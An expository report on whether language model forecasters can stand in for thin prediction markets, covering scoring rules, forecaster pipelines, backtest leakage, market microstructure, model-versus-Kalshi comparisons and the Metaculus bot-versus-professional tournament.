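# Can language model forecasters supply probability series where prediction markets are thin?

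## Probability series, scoring rules and how a language model forecaster works

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. The usual contract pays one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 25 cents implies a probability of roughly 25%. Researchers and policy staff now read these prices as running estimates of probability. But many of the events they care about have no market, or only a thin one, with so little trading that the price goes stale, jumps about or moves whenever one person places a large bet. A language model forecaster might fill the gap. It gives a large language model (the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude) a question about the future, usually lets the model search for evidence, and returns a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters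 on ForecastBench* reports that the best of these systems now score about level with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, on a running test called ForecastBench.

Suppose a policy analyst wants a weekly probability that a particular country will have a coup this year, or that a government will impose sanctions it has threatened. A single forecast of 6% supports a single decision. A probability series, meaning repeated dated estimates of the probability of one defined event, also shows how the estimate has changed. An estimate of 6% is a warning if it follows months at 1%, but closer to a relief if the probability has been falling from 30%.

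A series also lets the analyst match movements to news. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) gives an example from Kalshi, the largest federally regulated prediction market in the United States. The implied probability that the Federal Reserve would cut interest rates at its July 2025 meeting rose to 25% after remarks by two of its governors, then fell when the June employment report was stronger than expected. The New York Fed's survey of market expectations runs every six weeks and could easily have missed both moves.

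### The event and its wording

All of this assumes that the event stays the same from week to week. A usable question names an event, a deadline and the rules for resolution (settling the question as yes or no). *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example, whether SpaceX's Starship rocket will achieve liftoff before 1 May 2023. The rules require the rocket to leave the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59pm Eastern time on 30 April. Without the word "intact", people could dispute whether an explosion on the pad counted as liftoff.

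One such argument arose after US special forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in January 2026. A contract on the exchange Polymarket about Maduro's exit by the end of that month paid out (Fortune, 2026). A separate contract asked whether the United States would invade Venezuela. According to Quartz, Polymarket ruled that the raid did not qualify, because the contract required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". An analyst using both contracts to measure the same danger would have seen one go to 100% while the other stayed open.

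The coup question needs the same care. It has to be clear whether a failed attempt counts, or a president's resignation with soldiers outside the palace. Vague wording can move the probability as much as news does. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a human superforecaster who, asked whether the rate of common colds would halve by 2040, gave anything from 5% to 10% depending on how one read the question. The same essay points out that a user can ask a language model to answer the question as intended, since no trader stands to profit from a loophole. This is an advantage over a market, but a question without firm rules has no firm outcome, so nobody can score the forecast afterwards.

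### Scoring a probability

The standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. A forecaster's overall score is the mean across its forecasts.

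The squaring has a purpose. If an event's true probability is q and the forecaster reports f, the expected score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is zero only when f equals q, so a forecaster does best by reporting the probability it believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. The second term is the uncertainty in the event itself, which honest reporting cannot reduce.

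That second term causes trouble with rare events. If the true chance of a coup is 2%, an analyst who writes "2%" every week without following the news can expect a score of about 0.02. Market prices on a set of actively traded questions scored 0.1106 in a test reported in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), from the hedge fund Bridgewater. The analyst scores better only because the coup question is easier to score well on. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test in which half the questions are coin flips and half are events with a 5% chance. A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events and no insight into the coin flips scores 0.125. One with no special knowledge of the rare events but moderate skill at the coin flips gets a better score, about 0.10, even though the first would be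 more useful to anyone who wants early warning of coups.

The remedy is to use a skill score, which measures a forecaster against a reference on the same questions. It is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the reference's, so a score above zero means the forecaster did better than the reference. On the questions just mentioned, Bridgewater's system had a Brier score of 0.1258, which gives a skill score of +0.50 against someone who always answers 50% and −0.14 against the market price. A skill score therefore means little unless the reader knows the reference. For a coup series, the natural reference is the historical rate of coups.

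Some leaderboards, including ForecastBench, use a scale on which always answering 50% scores 50 points and perfect foresight scores 100. Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that a forecaster would score 68.9 points by assigning 68.9% to each of a list of events that all happened and 31.1% to each of a list of events that never did. This is equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097.

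Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often events happen, so about one in ten of the events a forecaster rates at 10% occurs. Calibration alone is a weak test of a forecaster, though people often rely on it. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and 100 questions, each asking whether a given cardinal will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which cardinals are more likely to win. A better informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. This forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of the cardinals rated at 10% won instead of one in ten.

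The Brier score correctly ranks the informed forecaster ahead of the uniform one, but only narrowly, at 0.0085 against 0.0099. Miscalibration adds 0.0005 to the informed forecaster's score, and distinguishing likely cardinals from unlikely ones subtracts 0.0019. A coup series that stayed at the historical rate for ten years could pass every calibration test and still be useless, because it would not distinguish high-risk periods from low-risk ones.

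### Inside a language model forecaster

In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) trace the design of current forecasters to the 2024 system of Halawi and colleagues.

The system starts with the question, some background, the resolution rules and the key dates. A language model writes queries for news search services, some from the question itself and some from sub-questions (for an election, these might cover polling, campaign money and the economy). A cheaper model rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, and the system drops the low-rated articles and summarises the rest. The forecasting model then receives the fifteen most relevant summaries, with instructions to restate the question, argue for yes and for no, weigh the arguments, settle on a first probability, and check it for overconfidence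 and against historical base rates. The system collects six forecasts this way, three from GPT-4 under different prompts and three from a version of GPT-4 with extra training on forecasts that had beaten the human crowd. The final answer is a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out the extremes.

On 914 test questions, the system built by Halawi and colleagues had a Brier score of 0.179, against 0.149 for the crowd (lower is better). Its score was 0.186 without the extra training and 0.206 without either the extra training or the news search, so most of the improvement came from the news search.

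Newer systems let the model choose each search query after reading the results of the previous one. In Bridgewater's tests on 498 ForecastBench questions, this kind of search improved the score from 0.1230 with no search to 0.1140 (lower is better). A weaker search service with queries fixed at the outset improved it only to 0.1217.

Forecasters ask a model the same question several times because its answers vary. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) tested a small open model whose forecasts were already medians of five draws. A second run with a different random seed moved the probability by 0.06 on average and flipped 12% of the forecasts. A larger model with better search may be steadier, but a weekly series built like this one would move by about six points in weeks when nothing happened. Averaging improved Alur and colleagues' score from 0.1182 with a single run to 0.1140 with the mean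 of ten, and most of the gain came by the fifth run.

Averaging is also hard to beat. When Alur and colleagues had a model read all ten forecasts and write a better one, the result was worse than the plain mean because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They succeeded with a supervisor model that looked for disagreements among the ten, ran further searches to settle them, and changed the average only when its confidence in the change was high. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) describes a system that uses separate prompts to get an outside view (how often such things happen), an inside view (what is particular about this case) and a contrarian view. The system averages the three, a further model call criticises the average, and a last call picks the final number.

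Many systems then adjust that number, because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, such as 60% where 85% would be right. The usual correction is Platt scaling, which in its simplest form multiplies the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by a constant. Alur and colleagues use the square root of 3, about 1.73, which turns 70% into 81% and 10% into 2%. On the 498 questions, this improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a bigger gain than averaging had given.

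Adjusting forecasts this way does not always help. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the same constant to its own averaged forecasts, and the score got slightly worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) instead estimates the constant from past forecasts, but warns that its test may make the method look better than it is, because the data used to set the constant still include forecasts of the same question on other dates. The adjustment is questionable for a coup series, because there are few past coups to estimate from, and because the difference between 10% and 2% hardly affects a Brier score but could decide whether an embassy draws up evacuation plans.

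Language model forecasts are cheap. Astral Codex Ten paid the company FutureSearch $8 for the forecast about colds, which took five minutes and cited 212 sources. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a team of human superforecasters would cost tens of thousands of dollars and take several weeks to answer one question. At $8 a forecast, weekly estimates for fifty events over a year would cost $20,800, about as much as one human answer. Model calls alone cost even less. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasters, lists 96,299 forecasting calls for $949.50, or about a cent each, excluding the charges for search and for screening out later information.

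### Live tests and backtests

Researchers can test such a system live or in a backtest. In a live test, they record forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, then wait and score them. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard, and note that it can take months or years. In a backtest, the system forecasts events that have already resolved, as if from some past date. Backtesting depends on the assumption, stated in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), that the model reasons only from information available at that date. Later information can get in through search results or the model's training, and make the system look better at forecasting than it is.

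Bridgewater's report contains both kinds of test and shows why people put up with the second. The backtest covered 322 markets at five dates each, 1,610 questions in all. The live test ran for a week in August 2025, and by 26 August only 64 of the sampled markets had closed. In the backtest the system did worse than the market price. In the live test it did slightly better, 0.1002 against 0.1111, and 64 markets are too few to say whether that was anything but luck. (The live test did settle one matter. Without search the system scored 0.3609, worse than answering 50% to everything.)

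Developers usually backtest for speed and sample size. They cannot wait a year to learn whether this month's version beats last month's. Researchers who need probability series often have a further reason, because they need values for past dates. Someone studying how the threat of sanctions has affected trade since 2023 needs a value for every week since then, and nobody recorded those forecasts at the time. The only option is a back-filled series, which a system produces today for past dates, and every value in it carries the risks of a backtest.

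*Forecast-Dojo* (2026) comes close to testing this use directly. It replays Polymarket events that opened and closed between June 2025 and June 2026, has the system forecast each one repeatedly over its life, and treats the market's daily price as the prevailing belief at the time. It keeps only events with enough trading on most days so that the price is reliable. This is sensible, but it excludes the thin markets, where a substitute is needed.

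A series that replaces a market price must therefore meet four conditions. It must be accurate on questions that have no market price for the model to copy. Its values for past dates must not use information that became available later. The models behind it must not all err in the same direction, since averaging cannot remove a shared error. Changes in the series must come from news about the event, not from random variation between runs.

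## Thin markets: what their prices are worth and how model forecasts compare with them

Policy questions often have a prediction market, but a thin one. Whether a language model's forecast should replace the market price depends on how inaccurate the price is, which cannot be judged from low trading volume alone.

### Signs of a thin market

A contract on a coup in one country before the end of the year might have a best offer to buy at 3 cents, a best offer to sell at 9 cents, and a last trade at 8 cents twelve days ago. An analyst could record the probability as 8% (the last trade) or 6% (the midpoint of the offers), and anything from 3% to 9% would be defensible. In a busy market, all of these figures would agree to within a cent or so.

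The spread is the gap between the highest standing offer to buy and the lowest standing offer to sell. In the classical explanation, given in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), people who post standing offers know that some of those who accept them are better informed, so they set their buying and selling prices far enough apart to cover the losses. In a coup market, for example, the better informed trader may be a military officer with inside knowledge. A wide spread makes last-trade prices jump about without news, for example from 9% when a buyer accepts the sellers' price to 3% when a seller accepts the buyers' price. The midpoint between the two offers is steadier, but with a spread of 6 cents it can still miss a rise in risk from 4% to 8%.

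An old price leaves out everything that has happened since the last trade. The series moves only when somebody trades again, so a researcher who matches price movements to news may credit the wrong event. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a study of Polymarket, guards against this by excluding a contract on any day when it has not traded in the previous three days.

Low-volume markets usually have few standing offers near the current price, so one modest bet can move the series by several points. Recorded volume can also overstate real trading, because some of it consists of wash trades, in which accounts trade back and forth and end up with the positions they started with. Fan and colleagues flagged 13.8% of the shares traded in the markets they studied as wash trades and removed them. They also ignored any trade worth less than a dollar.

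A researcher who wanted to avoid these problems might keep only contracts with at least $250,000 of daily volume, a spread under 5 cents and at least 14 days to run, but few contracts on policy risks would pass. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* counts 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket that help people monitor risks, with $3.8 billion of trading in total. The mean is about $1.3 million per market, but the median is only $82,000, too little to pass the filter even if all the trades had happened on one day. Much of the trading on these exchanges is on sports, which Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* put at 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's.

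### How accurate prices are

On average, market prices are good forecasts. In a 2026 PNAS paper, Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues tested about one million resolved contracts and questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and the forecasting platform Metaculus, covering twelve subject areas and horizons from hours to years. Events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time. The economist Alex Tabarrok discusses the paper in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026). The preprint, *The knowability of the future* (2026), also reports that forecasts become well calibrated early, when information is still scarce.

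There were systematic errors within that average. Avi Blizovsky (2026), in *Study from Tel Aviv University*, a Hebrew article on the science site Hayadan, reports that forecasts ran too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and also found that calibration varies with the subject, the time left and the size of the trade. The bias Blizovsky reports for military conflicts suggests that coup prices are somewhat high.

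The abstract of the PNAS paper gives results by platform, subject and horizon, but not by volume. Even if low-volume markets were well calibrated, their prices could still be stale. Suppose 8% was a fair price on 1 March for each of a hundred different coups. About eight of them will happen whether or not anyone trades again, so prices frozen on 1 March would still look well calibrated at the end of the year, despite missing all the news in between.

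Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects to the PNAS study for relying on calibration, which the conclave example showed to be a weak test. Decker compares Brier scores instead and finds that prediction market prices consistently beat the alternatives except sports betting odds, which themselves come from a market. In geopolitics, prediction market prices also beat ViEWS, a forecast of combat deaths from the University of Uppsala.

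Other comparisons also favor market prices. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that both Kalshi and Polymarket had better Brier scores than poll-based models in every state it studied in the US presidential race. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, used five years of Kalshi prices for seven American cities. By the end of the first hour of trading, the market-implied temperature had an error about 10% smaller than that of the best single public forecast.

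It is less clear that thin markets are worse than busy ones, though there is some evidence that they are. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts ran for only six days and attracted little money, and *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives* reports that their accuracy suffered. Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025) judged election models by the profit of a trader who bet according to their forecasts. Every model lost to the market on the headline contract, but some beat it convincingly on less visible races.

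However, *Price as Focal Point* (2026) finds that PredictIt was the most accurate of three exchanges in the 2024 election cycle, though it had the lowest volume and the tightest limits on how much one person could bet. Polymarket, with $2.4 billion of volume, was the least accurate. The measure was crude, since it counted how often a price was on the right side of chance, and the exchanges differ in many ways besides volume. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) covers 1,141 markets over twelve years, with about one million trades, or fewer than 900 per market on average. The average gap between forecast and observed frequency was under one percentage point. Hypermind is reporting on its own markets, but the record is long.

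Decker also found no general tendency for larger markets to be more accurate. That comparison is weak evidence about whether size affects accuracy, because people bet on whatever interests them, and interesting events may be easier or harder to forecast than dull ones. So Decker studied money that enters markets by luck. Polymarket users who win a bet spend much of the winnings on the sorts of markets they already trade. If somebody who bets on elections and on New York weather wins an even bet on an election, extra money reaches the weather markets for reasons unrelated to the weather. In the short run, this extra money changed neither prices nor accuracy. Decker acknowledges that traders may still do better research when they expect a large market.

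These results suggest that price accuracy depends more on informed traders than on the amount of money traded. Temperature traders have excellent public data and repeat the same bet every day. A contract on a coup in a small country may have no informed trader, and a few thousand dollars from uninformed traders would not make up for that.

### Whether an event will happen and when

Prices in well-traded markets have another serious weakness for early warning, which is that an event can look likely or unlikely depending on the deadline of the contract an analyst follows. On 21 February 2026, a week before the United States struck Iran, 25 Polymarket contracts asked whether a strike would come by various dates. The contract for 28 February was at 20 cents, the one for 31 March at 63 cents and the one for 31 December at 75 cents. Fan and colleagues call such a set of contracts a deadline ladder.

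The study covers all 1.24 billion trades on Polymarket up to September 2026. From 3,686 markets on geopolitical conflicts, it identifies 208 unscheduled events that happened and dates each by the first web report that met the market's resolution rules. It compares these with 51 central bank interest rate decisions, whose dates are known in advance, and measures how often the price was at least 50 cents shortly before the news.

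One day before the first report, that was true of 56% of the geopolitical events (109 of the 193 with a contract then trading) and of all 51 rate decisions. Seven days before, the figures were 43% and 98%. The median price one day ahead varied widely by kind of event. It was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, 76 cents for sanctions and diplomatic measures, and 32 cents for military strikes and for ceasefires.

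The 56% shows how much warning an embassy would have had, but it does not show that the prices were wrong. Fan and colleagues selected events that happened, and good forecasts of uncertain events will often be below 50%. If a forecaster gives ten possible strikes a 30% chance each and three happen, the forecaster was right, yet all three events count as misses on this measure. The 56% is still more informative than the 90.4% accuracy one month ahead that Polymarket has advertised, which counts a market as correct if its price was on the right side of 50 cents. Since 74% of settled yes-or-no markets on Polymarket resolved No, always betting on No would be right 74% of the time.

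Much of the difficulty is in forecasting when an event will happen. The price for the last deadline in a ladder gives the probability that the event happens at all within the period. Dividing the price for an earlier deadline by this price gives the probability that the event happens by the earlier deadline, if it happens within the period. For a strike by 28 February, this was 0.20/0.75, or about 27%. Fan and colleagues scored the two parts separately over 12,573 daily readings of 282 ladders. Compared with simple reference forecasts, prices added 0.25 bits of information per reading about whether the event would happen and 0.04 bits about when. The confidence interval for the timing gain includes zero.

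Prices on the Iran contracts were wrong about the date in both directions. On 14 January the contract for a strike by the end of that month reached 78 cents, but no strike happened by then. The February contract traded near 60 cents at the end of January and had fallen to 7 cents the day before the strike.

A ladder does allow a better reading than any single contract. Let S(d) be the probability that the event has not happened by date d, which is one minus the price for that deadline. If the daily risk is constant between two deadlines a and b, then for a date s between them

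S(s) = S(a) × (S(b)/S(a))^((s − a)/(b − a)).

Using the February and March prices above alone, we find that S falls from 0.80 to 0.37 over 31 days. This implies a daily risk of about 2.5% and puts the probability of a strike by 14 March at about 44%.

Fan and colleagues used this method to estimate the chance of an event within the next seven days, and compared the estimate with the price of the first contract whose deadline was at least seven days away. The ladder had a Brier score of 0.033 and the single contract 0.062. Events followed within seven days in 3.9% of cases, so a forecaster who knew that rate and always answered 3.9% would have scored about 0.038. The ladder was slightly better than this constant forecast, while the single price was much worse as a seven-day forecast because it includes the risk of an event after the seven days.

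Fan and colleagues found no sign that contracts with more trading gave earlier warning, after allowing for the type of event, the deadline and the age of the contract. For 76 of the 208 events, the most heavily traded contract opened less than a week before the event, so it could not provide a month of price history. A language model forecaster can cover the missing weeks and answer "within seven days?" directly, without a ladder, but this is an advantage only if its forecasts are good.

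### Model forecasts against Kalshi prices

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten language models with prices on 150 Kalshi contracts, thirty each from politics, sports, macroeconomics, science and technology, and financial markets. Total trading per contract ranged from $5,600 to $41.3 million, with a median of $35,000, less than half the median that Asterisk found for markets on risks. The median contract ran for 89 days, and 73% resolved No.

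Each model forecast each contract at 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 99% of the way from opening to close, once with web search and once without, for 15,000 forecasts in all. The models never saw the price, so they could not copy it. The search tool returned only results dated before the forecast. The skill scores below are all for forecasts made with search, and they use the market price at the time of the forecast as the reference.

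| Model | Price from 40% to 60%, at any point | Opening (1%) | 25% | 50% | 75% | Close (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.301 | +0.167 | +0.059 | −0.136 | −0.165 | −0.829 |
| Kimi-k2.5 | +0.179 | +0.118 | −0.022 | −0.311 | −0.579 | −0.942 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.217 | +0.085 | −0.095 | −0.344 | −0.595 | −0.960 |
| Kimi-k2 | +0.098 | +0.011 | −0.113 | −0.601 | −0.912 | −0.823 |
| Grok 4.1-fast | +0.002 | −0.003 | −0.071 | −0.314 | −0.621 | −0.909 |
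| Intellect-3 | −0.109 | −0.057 | −0.433 | −0.641 | −0.698 | −1.736 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | +0.041 | −0.064 | −0.424 | −0.690 | −0.870 | −1.158 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.047 | −0.084 | −0.250 | −0.373 | −0.510 | −0.734 |
| Trinity Large | −0.041 | −0.128 | −0.275 | −0.581 | −0.684 | −1.716 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.123 | −0.132 | −0.401 | −0.955 | −1.018 | −1.334 |

Four of the ten models beat the market price just after a contract opened, only Claude Opus 4.5 still did so a quarter of the way through, and all ten did much worse than the price near the close. Across all five time points, no model beat the price. Claude came closest, at −0.068, and averaging its forecasts with Kimi-k2.5's narrowed the loss to −0.041. Lee and colleagues suggest that few people trade a new contract and its price is slow to reflect public news, so a model with web search can find news the price has missed. Later, the price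 reflects news continuously, while the model searches only occasionally.

In the first column of scores, seven of the ten models beat the price when it was within ten points of 50%. When the price was below 10% or above 90%, all the models did worse than the price, with scores from −0.692 to −1.680. Claude's forecasts followed the same pattern when they were more than 20 points from the price. They were closer to the outcome than the price was 80.9% of the time if the price was near 50%, and 19.8% of the time if it was near 0% or 100%.

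The results by subject are discouraging for policy work. Claude beat the price in sports (+0.294) and macroeconomics (+0.163), but every model did worse than the price in financial markets and in politics, where scores ran from −0.376 to −1.020. Search made seven of the ten models worse at political forecasts, and GPT-5.2 went from almost level with the price (−0.005) to −0.484. Lee and colleagues think some subjects may depend more on information that is not on the public web, which seems true of coups.

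### What a win over a thin price proves

There are several reasons to discount the early wins, which would otherwise suggest that models can substitute for thin markets, since newly opened contracts are usually thin.

Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and each early score is based on 150 contracts, with one forecast per contract. They say that comparisons between subgroups need caution. The column for prices near 50% is based on 129 forecasts per model, but some of these are repeated forecasts of the same contract, so they provide less evidence than 129 forecasts of different contracts would.

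Later information may also have helped the models. The search was filtered by date after the fact, and such filters let some later material through. The risk is greatest just after a contract opens, when the most news is still to come. The models may also have learned later information in training. Lee and colleagues kept only contracts that resolved after October 2025, the latest training cutoff that any of the developers had stated. But the median contract ran for 89 days, so a contract that resolved in November could easily have opened in August, and a model might have learned from its training text what happened in September. GPT-5.2 had a skill score of +0.125 at opening without search. It may have had a better sense of base rates than the first few traders, or it may have learned in training about events after the contracts opened.

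A larger live test could fix those faults, but a weak reference is harder to fix. Suppose an event has a true probability of 30% and a thin market prices it at 50%. The price has an expected Brier score of 0.25, of which 0.21 comes from the uncertainty in the event itself and 0.04 from the 20-point error. A model forecast of 45% is still 15 points off, but its expected score is 0.2325, which gives it a skill score of +0.07 against the market.

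The same arithmetic applies to TimeSeek. If every opening price had been 50%, a forecaster who answered 27% (the share that resolved Yes) to every question would have had a skill score of +0.21 without knowing anything about the individual contracts. No model scored that high just after opening. The real opening prices were surely better than a uniform 50%, but nobody can tell from the skill score alone how much of Claude's +0.167 reflects insight into events and how much reflects careless early trading. A price of 50% in a thin market is especially hard to interpret, because it may mean that traders have studied the question and cannot decide, or that nobody has studied it.

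Near the end of a contract's life, comparison with the market price exaggerates how badly the models do. If the price is 98% and the event happens, the price gets a Brier score of 0.0004 and a model that said 90% gets 0.01, which is twenty-five times worse. Yet the two forecasts agree for most purposes, except in cases such as evacuation planning.

A fairer test would compare both the model and the thin-market price with the historical rate of such events, and would also compare the model with more reliable prices. Bridgewater's system came close to the price in busy markets, which is better evidence of ability than beating a thin-market price. This is still indirect evidence about obscure questions, because events that attract heavy trading also attract heavy news coverage, which gives the model more information.

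Trading profits are another kind of evidence, and more recent than TimeSeek's models. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten described a startup founder whose forecasting system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another who had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by a wide margin. Making $2 million in markets as small as TimeSeek's would be hard, so some of that money probably came from busier ones. A trader can also choose which contracts to bet on, but a probability series needs a number every week, even when the system has no edge.

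### Correcting a thin price instead of replacing it

A poor price still contains some information, and a model that is worse than the price may have different information. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, separate two questions that comparisons like TimeSeek's run together: whether a model should replace an existing forecast, and whether it can improve one. If g is the existing forecast, f the model's forecast and y the outcome, a combined forecast is

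h = g + λ(f − g),

where λ is the share of the disagreement to accept. The value of λ that gives the best expected Brier score is

λ = −E[(f − g)(g − y)] / E[(f − g)²],

where E stands for the average over many questions. The numerator is positive when the model tends to sit above prices that are too low and below prices that are too high. The size of the disagreement does not make it useful. What counts is whether it tends to point away from the price's error.

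Four open-weight models forecast 4,974 resolved questions from markets, forecasting crowds and statistical series, without search or access to the price. The best model alone had a Brier score of 0.0946, 25% worse than the 0.0757 for the existing forecasts after recalibration. Combining this model's forecasts with the existing ones, using weights set for each source from past questions, lowered the score to 0.0732, an improvement of 3.35% over the existing forecasts (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%).

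Tiwari and colleagues then ranked the market and crowd questions by participation, measured by volume and number of traders for markets and by number of forecasters for crowds. The models' combined weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the least participation and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. If the price is 30% and the models forecast 50%, those weights give roughly 34% in a thin market and 30.6% in a busy one. A simpler version of the method, tested on later questions, improved the Brier score by 0.0020 in the thinnest quarter and by 0.0002 in the busiest, where the gain was indistinguishable from zero.

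This is the best evidence for using models in thin markets, but it comes from a backtest, and on a separate set of 1,173 later questions the interval for the method's improvement includes zero. The models were also weak by current standards and could not look anything up, so a better system would probably get a larger weight. Alur and colleagues, whose system does search, found that averaging its forecasts with the price beat the price alone even in busy markets. But Tiwari and colleagues' estimates give the price about four-fifths of the weight even where trading is thinnest, so a researcher should not discard a bad price.

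*Performance of Large Language Models in Prediction Markets* (Halldórsson, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compares daily forecasts from six models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek R1, with Polymarket prices recorded at the same time. The models received summaries of recent news and forecast 53 contracts live. The price was more accurate than the models at every level of trading volume and every stage of a market's life. The median gap in Brier score was only 0.003 to 0.005 in the third of markets with the least volume, and usually more than 0.07 in the others.

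Halldórsson concludes that models come closest to the price where liquidity is low. That fits the pattern that Tiwari and colleagues found, but easy questions could also explain it. If the low-volume markets were mostly on events that nobody expected to happen, the price might be 1% and the model's forecast 6%. When the event failed to happen, their Brier scores would differ by only 0.0035, so the model would look nearly as good as the market even though its probability was six times as high.

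The thesis also tested a regression that combined the price with the six models' forecasts. In simulated trades, it earned nearly 10 cents per contract on the markets used to fit it, but less than 1 cent on markets left out of the fitting. Betting on whichever side the price favoured earned almost four times as much in total. The 53 markets provided too little data to set seven weights. Tiwari and colleagues partly avoid this problem by pulling the weights for each source towards an overall average, and by returning the unaltered price until at least 150 past questions have resolved. Questions about coups in one region will take a long time to reach that number, so anyone forecasting them will have to use weights fitted to other subjects.

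## Comparisons with human forecasting tournaments

A thin market's price is a poor benchmark, so researchers also compare language model forecasters with people who have good forecasting records. FutureEval, a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, gives the same live questions to ten professional forecasters and to automated forecasters, most of which use language models. ForecastBench gives current systems new questions every two weeks and compares their scores with those of superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. FutureEval's comparison is direct but covers only about a hundred questions a season. ForecastBench has far more questions, but no current system has answered any of the superforecasters' questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment.

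### FutureEval: ten professionals against ten bots

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the January to April 2026 season. Metaculus posted a new question every two hours and gave the bots ninety minutes to answer it. Typical questions asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, or whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Ten professionals, whom Metaculus picks for their record on the site and their clear explanations, answered a random sample of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last ninety minutes of those three days, without seeing the professionals' forecasts.

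Metaculus then formed a team from the ten bots with the highest total scores on the questions that the professionals had not answered. Picking the team on the shared questions would have favoured bots that were lucky on them. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

If the event happens, the bot team's score against the professionals is

100 × ln(b/p),

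where b is the bots' probability and p is the professionals'. If the event does not happen, the formula uses the probabilities they gave to "no". Suppose the professionals gave 70% to an event that happened and the bots gave it 60%. The bots score about −15. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a positive score means the bots did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
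|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (derived from the p-value) |

A score of −20.03 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did, for example 57% where the professionals gave 70%. A score of −0.26 would mean 69.8% against 70%. The bots made no visible progress over the first four seasons, but they improved sharply between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. The intervals for those two seasons do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. There is no score for the second half of 2025, so it is unclear whether the improvement was gradual.

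The best individual professionals were still ahead of the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten professionals beat each of the 274 bots. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Luck affects such rankings, but it should favour a bot for first place because there were so many more bots than professionals. The rankings use total scores, which puts bots that miss questions at a slight disadvantage. In spring, the bot Preseen-Chestnut had the fifth-best average score among people and bots, but it answered only 71 of the 99 shared questions and came fifteenth.

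The bot team could match the professional team even though the best professionals beat every bot. Averaging probably helps the bots more, since each professional could already learn from the other nine before settling on a forecast. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots lowers a team's score, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08 in summer.

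In the spring results, the bots scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, the kind a probability series uses, and +3.47 on numerical ones. Wilson warns that these samples are small. The professionals had the better score on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

Good results also depend on how the system uses its model. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which each search the internet, run a prompt of about thirty lines and average five forecasts. In spring, the best of these used GPT-5.1 and came 18th of 173. It was the first season in which none reached the top ten. An analyst who types a question into a chatbot is therefore unlikely to match the professionals.

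### What a p-value of 0.935 means

The gap of 0.26 points in summer 2026 has a two-sided p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, in 93.5% of such seasons. This is not the probability that the teams are equally skilled. A test with few questions will often give a high p-value even when one team is better.

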